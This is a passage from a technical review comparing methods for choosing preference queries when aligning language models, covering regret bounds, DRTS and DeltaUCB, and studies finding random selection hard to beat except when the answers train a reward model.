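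Mehta and colleagues also prove a bound on regret for the worst prompt. Pásztor and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes the same kind of smooth model fits both the reward and the probability of each preference. Das and colleagues' assumptions match the Bradley-Terry model better.

Neither score accounts for how often users send a prompt. A developer who cares about average quality might want to weight the scores by frequency, as the more successful version of PAC-EIG does. Das and Mehta's worst-case measure gives a prompt that users send once a year the same importance as one they send every minute.

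### Asking only which response wins

Zhao and Jun change the goal. They start with a fixed pool of prompts, each with two responses, and want to predict the better response in every pair. The learner therefore needs only the sign of $\mathbf{z}^\top \boldsymbol\theta^*$. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty,

$$D_t(\mathbf{z}) - \big|\mathbf{z}^\top \hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_t\big|,$$

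where $\hat{\boldsymbol\theta}_t$ is the current estimate and $D_t(\mathbf{z})$ is half the width of the confidence interval. The score is how far the interval extends past zero on its shorter side. For the four responses, adding the two deviations to get $D_t$, A and B score $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, while B and C score only 0.1. The rule selects A and B.

Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving in questions with an example of $d$ unrelated pairs. The reward difference is 1 in all but one pair, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule that always asks about the widest interval spreads its questions evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. The total number of questions grows like $d/\epsilon^2$, compared with $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ for the greedy rule. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 questions compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove the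 greedy rule's advantage for this example only.

Their more general guarantee belongs to a second algorithm, which divides the questions among the pairs in stages. It limits the number of labels the learner needs to classify every pair correctly with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The main term is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\boldsymbol\omega} \max_{\mathbf{z}} \frac{\mathbf{z}^\top H(\boldsymbol\omega, \boldsymbol\theta^*)^{-1} \mathbf{z}}{(\mathbf{z}^\top \boldsymbol\theta^*)^2},$$

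where $\boldsymbol\omega$ gives the share of questions for each pair and $H$ is the resulting information per question. The number is large when some pair is both hard to measure and nearly tied. The analysis assumes a linear reward, a known formula for human error and no exact ties. The algorithm also needs to know in advance how uninformative the most predictable answers could be.

For the Bradley-Terry model, Zhao and Jun compare $\rho^*$ with a lower limit that applies to any method with the same guarantee. They show that $\rho^*$ is at most 1.2 times this limit if no reward difference is larger than 2, and at most 19 times if differences can reach 5. In practice, the algorithm also has to ask all the questions from its main stages a second time at the end, because its confidence formula isn't valid for questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

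Classifying every pair is a different goal from keeping regret low. In the example with 100 pairs, half of the 200 questions are about the near-tie, where the wrong choice would lose only 0.1. A developer willing to accept that loss could skip those questions. The rule can also ask about responses that the model should never give. If a fifth response E had an estimate of −1.5 ± 0.4, the pair D and E would score 0.7, and the rule would ask about it next, ahead of A and B.

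Zhao and Jun defend the stricter goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than identify the best response. A model that identifies the best of three responses has no final regret on that prompt, even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order. That error could matter later, because training uses the reward model to score whatever the language model writes, and early in training few of those responses may be the best available.

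### Rewarding the model for unfamiliar responses

All the rules so far choose from existing responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train the language model to write responses that past comparisons don't cover well. Their method, DEPO, measures how unfamiliar a pair is by

$$b_t(x, y, y') = c_t \sqrt{\mathbf{z}^\top V_t^{-1} \mathbf{z}}, \qquad V_t = \nu \mathbf{1} + \sum_{i \leq t} \mathbf{z}_i \mathbf{z}_i^\top,$$

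where $\mathbf{z}$ is again the difference in features, $\nu$ is a small constant and $c_t$ sets the size of the bonus. This is nearly Das and colleagues' score for prompts. DEPO adds $b_t$ to the reward difference that direct preference optimization implies, converts the sum into a probability of winning, and trains the model to raise that probability as well as to fit the comparisons. A response can then stay attractive because it might be good, even if early answers went against it.

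The guarantee bounds a third version of cumulative regret. In each round, the current policy and a separate sampling policy each write a response. Preference regret is the probability that the best policy would beat the sampler, minus the probability that the current policy does. This can be very small when the sampler is weak. If the sampler wrote D and the current policy wrote C, the regret would be $0.97 - 0.88 = 0.09$, although C is 1.5 units worse than A.

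Zhang and colleagues prove that total preference regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is linear and the set of possible reward functions is finite. The part due to exploration is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the largest possible reward difference. This factor appears because nearly certain answers reveal little about how much two responses differ in reward.

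They also give a bound of order $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$, when the comparisons vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction of the feature space. Their own assumptions seem to rule out the improvement they claim for this bound. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so their average variation, summed over all $d$ directions, is at most 1, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. Then $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt{T}$, which is no better than the bound without the condition.

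The bound is also too loose to describe a practical training run. Preference regret can't exceed 1 per round, so its total over $T$ rounds can't exceed $T$. The experiments use $d = 512$ features, so even without the bound's other factors, $d\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than $T$ only after 262,144 comparisons.

The version of DEPO that Zhang and colleagues run replaces the bonus on new responses with one on responses it has already sampled. Training raises the probability of each sampled response $y'$ with a strength proportional to $\psi'(u + b_t)$, where $u = \lambda \log[\pi(y' \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)]$ and $\psi'$ is the slope of $\psi$. If a response is as likely as it was under the reference model, $u = 0$, and an uncertainty of $b_t = 2$ lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.10. If training has made the response much less likely, with $u = -4$, the same uncertainty raises the slope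 from 0.02 to 0.10. The practical bonus can therefore help recover responses whose probability training reduced too early, but it weakens the training signal for uncertain responses that are still likely.

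## Do regret-minimizing rules beat random selection for language models?

Regret-minimizing rules usually don't beat random selection in the experiments that compare them most directly. Melikidze and colleagues collected preference data with double Thompson sampling and with MaxMinLCB, and the language models they trained on those data mostly did worse than ones trained on random pairs. But other researchers report large gains from choosing questions carefully, in one case with double Thompson sampling. Much of the conflict arises because a comparison is evidence about the reward and can also be an example from which the language model learns directly.

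### How ActiveUltraFeedback collects its data

ActiveUltraFeedback works through about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, in batches of 64. Thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, supply the responses. After each batch, the program updates the ensemble of 20 small networks that estimates the rewards.

The judge is Qwen 3 235B, a large language model. It scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average wins. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, it agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time, so its preferences only roughly approximate people's.

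Once the data are complete, Melikidze and colleagues discard the ensemble and train two new models, both from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. One is a reward model, which they test on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The other is a language model trained by direct preference optimization, which they test on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.

### Two rules that look for a gap in quality

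Melikidze and colleagues also introduce two rules of their own. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a reward for every response, uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, and takes the top response. It then draws again and takes the bottom one. DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the first response's chance of winning:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{y \neq y'} \overline{p}(y \succ y') = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \neq y'} \psi(\overline{r}_y - \underline{r}_{y'}).$$

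Because $\psi$ is increasing, this usually means comparing the response with the highest upper bound to the one with the lowest lower bound.

In the earlier example with four responses, DeltaUCB picks A and D. DRTS always includes D, and pairs it with A 74% of the time and with B 26%. InfoMax ranks the pair A and D last because the learner already assigns A a 97% chance of beating D, so the answer provides at most 0.2 bits of information.

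Both rules build on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. Their own method, DeltaQwen, pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better instead of asking a judge.

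The table shows the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses, followed by the gains over the starting model. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 1. The starting model scores 0.506 on the four language-model tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
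| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (no judge) | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, all three bandit rules produced worse language models than random choice. The same happened with three other collections of prompts. For the reward model, InfoMax did about as well as random choice.

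Choosing pairs with DRTS or DeltaUCB improved the language model more than twice as much as choosing them at random. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random pairs.

The tuning makes the bandit rules' failure more convincing, because Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the best, while random choice had no such settings to tune. The same tuning may slightly inflate the new rules' results. Over five repeated runs, the language model's average gain was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, still far above random choice. But the reward model's average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. The repeats may not have used the settings tuned for reward models, but they provide little evidence that the new rules beat random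 choice there.

### Why two strong responses teach so little

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB selected better responses than random selection did, with average scores of 4.7 to 4.8 compared with 4.0. But on average, the winner of a pair scored only 0.27 points more than the loser with double Thompson sampling and 0.18 more with MaxMinLCB, compared with 0.96 with random selection. Melikidze and colleagues argue that pairs with such small gaps give the language model a weak and noisy training signal.

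The first step of direct preference optimization shows how this can happen. At the start, the language model $\pi$ is identical to the reference model, so it implies that either response has a 50% chance of winning. If $y$ wins, training pushes the model towards $y$ and away from $y'$. If $y'$ wins, it pushes equally hard the other way. When $y$ wins with probability $p$, the average push is

$$\lambda\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big].$$

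The factor $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is 0.47 for A and D but only 0.05 for A and B. Each answer about A and B moves the model as much as any other answer does, but most of that movement cancels out across many answers.

The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback gives the same scores every time. But when two responses score as close as 4.86 and 4.58, the judge's quirks may decide which one wins, and those quirks may train the model toward different behavior on different prompts.

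The size of the gap doesn't fully explain how good the resulting language model is. Comparing the best and worst of all 30 responses gave the largest gap, but DeltaQwen produced a better language model with half that gap. InfoMax had almost twice the gap of double Thompson sampling and did no better. Its winning responses scored only 3.67, so the model was learning to prefer mediocre responses to slightly worse ones. InfoMax favoured small, older models because their quality was erratic and therefore uncertain.

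A test with smaller pools supports the explanation more directly. When DRTS could choose only among responses from the 15 largest models, the language model's gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, about the same as double Thompson sampling's gain with the full pool. With responses from the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090, so DRTS evidently needs some bad responses to choose from.

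The results also depend on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to direct preference optimization. With IPO, the gain was 0.128 for double Thompson sampling, 0.123 for random choice, 0.126 for DeltaUCB and 0.158 for DRTS. With SimPO, double Thompson sampling again gained less than random choice, 0.103 against 0.166. MaxMinLCB gained only 0.007 with either method.

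### Nobody needed low regret during collection

In ActiveUltraFeedback, no user reads the compared responses, so a bad response does no harm. Rules that avoid bad responses give up useful contrast for no benefit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these rules fail at their intended task.

A rule aimed at the final policy could well fail in the same way. In the example, a value-of-information rule would also choose two strong responses, because "A or B?" is the most valuable question and "A or D?" has almost no value. If the language model were then trained on that pair, it would again learn little.

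The definition of a question's value assumes that the learner updates its reward estimates and then picks the best response it knows of. Direct preference optimization instead learns only from the pairs in the data, so a pair can be valuable for training even when its answer is obvious. DeltaQwen is an extreme case, since it produces good training pairs without asking any questions.

A learner could separate the two jobs by asking about A and B, using the answer to improve a reward model, and then having the reward model label A and D as a training pair. Melikidze and colleagues didn't train any language model this way, so their results don't show how well the bandit rules would work in that case.

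Their reward-model results are the closest evidence, and double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also did worse than random choice in them. But RewardBench 2 covers factual errors, mathematics and safety, and a reward model trained mostly on strong responses may get few examples of mistakes in these areas. The maximum-regret rule for robots had a similar weakness.

### Random pairs in online training

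In online training, the language model itself generates the responses, and the questions change as it improves. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in this setting with direct preference optimization. It used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, 10,000 examples for each of three goals (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following), and three runs of each combination.

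Their active rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Like DRTS, it looks for a large gap, but it measures the gap differently. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implied difference is zero and the rule has no basis for choosing a pair.

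Later in training, a large difference means the model already strongly favours one response. Direct preference optimization weights each pair by the probability the model gave to the wrong ordering. If the difference is 3 and the model has the order right, that weight is 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the model is undecided. The model therefore learns much from the selected pairs only when it is confidently wrong about them.

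The table gives some of the results. A win rate of 0.5 means the judge rates the trained model's responses no better than the starting model's. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Goal and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
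| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.581 | 0.516 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 | 0.720 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.736 | 0.727 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.426 | 0.615 | −9.4 | −9.5 |

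Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations that Oh and colleagues report, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Several of the active rule's wins came in combinations where some of the random-selection runs collapsed.

Collapse also makes the win rates hard to trust, because the same judge that labels the training pairs also scores the result. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 0.70.

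Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help prevent such failures. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with a weaker judge, DeBERTa, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Active selection didn't help in every setting. On instruction following with the Skywork judge, both methods lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by more than nine points. With DeBERTa, active selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points, while random selection raised it slightly. With only three runs per combination, one collapsed run is enough to produce averages like these.

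Active selection didn't save any labels, and it also took 181 seconds per round of questions and training, compared with nine for random selection. The lack of savings is the stronger objection. If a round covers 64 pairs, the extra time is under three seconds per label, which would be worthwhile if people supplied the labels and the rule saved even a few of them.

Oh and colleagues tested only this active rule, which doesn't try to minimize regret or identify the best policy. Their study shows how well random selection can perform online, but it doesn't compare random selection with the bandit rules.

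### Prompts whose responses differ in quality

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by how much the quality of the responses varies. For two responses that the model writes independently, they define the preference variance of a prompt as

$$\mathrm{PVar}[x] = \operatorname{Var}_{y, y'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y, y'}\Big[\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

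The mean is one half because every pair can occur in either order. The variance is therefore the average square of $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, the same factor that sets the average push in direct preference optimization. The variance can't exceed 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of different responses, it is 0.13 for the prompt with A, B, C and D, but would be only 0.0025 if A and B were the only responses.

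Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's training gradient has a norm of at most $C \cdot \mathrm{PVar}[x]^{1/3}$, where $C$ depends on the model and the length of its responses. The model therefore can't learn much from a prompt with very low variance. Higher variance raises the limit, but doesn't guarantee a large gradient or one that improves the model. Because of the cube root, the limit falls slowly, so reducing the variance from 0.13 to 0.0025 divides it by about 50 but divides the limit by less than four.

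To estimate the variance, they generated five responses per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They trained 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on different halves of two data sets. Training on the half with the highest variance beat training on a random half in all four combinations of model and data set, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for response length, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. They gave no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be chance.

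Selecting for high variance also worked better than selecting for a large gap between the best and worst responses, with win rates 1.0 to 2.0 points higher across two data sets and three reward models. A single terrible response among five is enough to create a large gap. If the other four are equally good, only four of the ten possible pairs differ in quality, compared with six if two responses are good and three are bad.

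In another test, Guo and colleagues used the existing labels in UltraFeedback. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full data set. They didn't compare this with a random 10%, so the result doesn't show how much the selection contributed. They also describe the labels as human, although UltraFeedback's preference labels come from a language model.

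Preference variance can be high even when the reward model has no uncertainty about how good each response is, so it is useful for selecting training examples but helps little in choosing questions that would improve the reward model.

### Where choosing questions helped

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared random questions with several active rules. Double Thompson sampling did best and needed far fewer questions to reach a high level of performance. They updated only the reward model, so the compared pairs never had to serve as training examples for the language model.

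Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, applied Thompson sampling to online training and report that their method needs less feedback than existing ones. The method also includes a reward model with uncertainty estimates, a new way of searching for responses and a mixed form of preference learning, so its overall advantage doesn't isolate the effect of how it chooses questions.

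Mehta and colleagues turned their rule for selecting prompts into a training method, AE-Borda-DPO, in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023). In each round, the learner applies the rule to a large batch of prompts and trains on the answers with direct preference optimization. Choosing the opponent at random, as the rule does, may avoid some of the near-ties that hurt double Thompson sampling, although Mehta and colleagues didn't choose it for that reason.

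The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, who include members of the 2024 team. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. They put the gains in earlier work, including the prompt-selection rules of Mehta and colleagues and of Das and colleagues, at two to five times.

For each prompt, the current language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, writes 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 networks predicts the result of comparing each pair of responses, and the learner asks about the pair on which those predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule ranked comparing "positive" with "Neutral." above comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

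This is close to InfoMax, which did badly in ActiveUltraFeedback. One difference is that Asghari and colleagues compute each network's prediction before measuring disagreement, so constant offsets between networks cancel out.

A bigger difference is that the answer updates a reward model, which then selects most of the pairs that train the language model, mainly by pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The learner asked about only a quarter of the training pairs. The questions can therefore be informative while the responses in the training pairs differ widely in quality.

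The update for response $y$ in a pair is proportional to

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right) \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. A further term keeps the model close to an average of its recent versions. Training uses each pair in both orders, so the $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ parts have opposite signs, while $\varepsilon$ slightly raises the probability of both responses. Without it, the model's performance collapsed after a certain amount of training unless they lowered the learning rate.

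The tenfold saving reflects online training as well as the choice of questions, because the baseline was offline. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that asked about random pairs but otherwise trained in nearly the same way as their method. They report that online training and the choice of questions each brought large savings. Their 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is a projection that extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they used.

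### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares four of the studies on the features most likely to matter.

| Study | Source of responses | Role of the answers | Starting model | Active selection against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 other models | Train the language model directly | 8 billion parameters | Bandit rules worse, gap-seeking rules better |
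| Oh and colleagues | Current model | Train the language model directly | 1.7 to 7 billion | Mostly no better, sometimes worse |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting model | Train the language model directly | 7 to 8 billion | Slightly better |
| Asghari and colleagues | Current model | Train a reward model that selects further pairs | 9 billion | Better |

Online training can't explain the difference, since Oh et al. and Asghari et al. both train online and reach opposite conclusions. Oh et al. suspect that modern models are already so capable that random pairs of their responses are informative enough. But Asghari et al. found large gains with a bigger model than any Oh et al. used, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because they used different versions of Gemma and Asghari et al. had up to 20 times as many labels.

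How the answers were used fits the results better. Rules that favored uncertainty or strong responses did well when the answers trained a reward model, and badly when the compared pair was itself the training example. In the second case, only selections that provided contrast helped. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model without a reward model, and none of those attempts matched their main method. However, these studies differ in many other ways, and no experiment has changed only how the answers are used.

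The simulated annotator may also have favoured Asghari and colleagues' method. It is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro that chooses between responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, as their learner assumes, and it also scores the final responses. Real annotators disagree with one another and get tired, and comparisons where an ensemble's predictions are uncertain may also be hard for people to judge.
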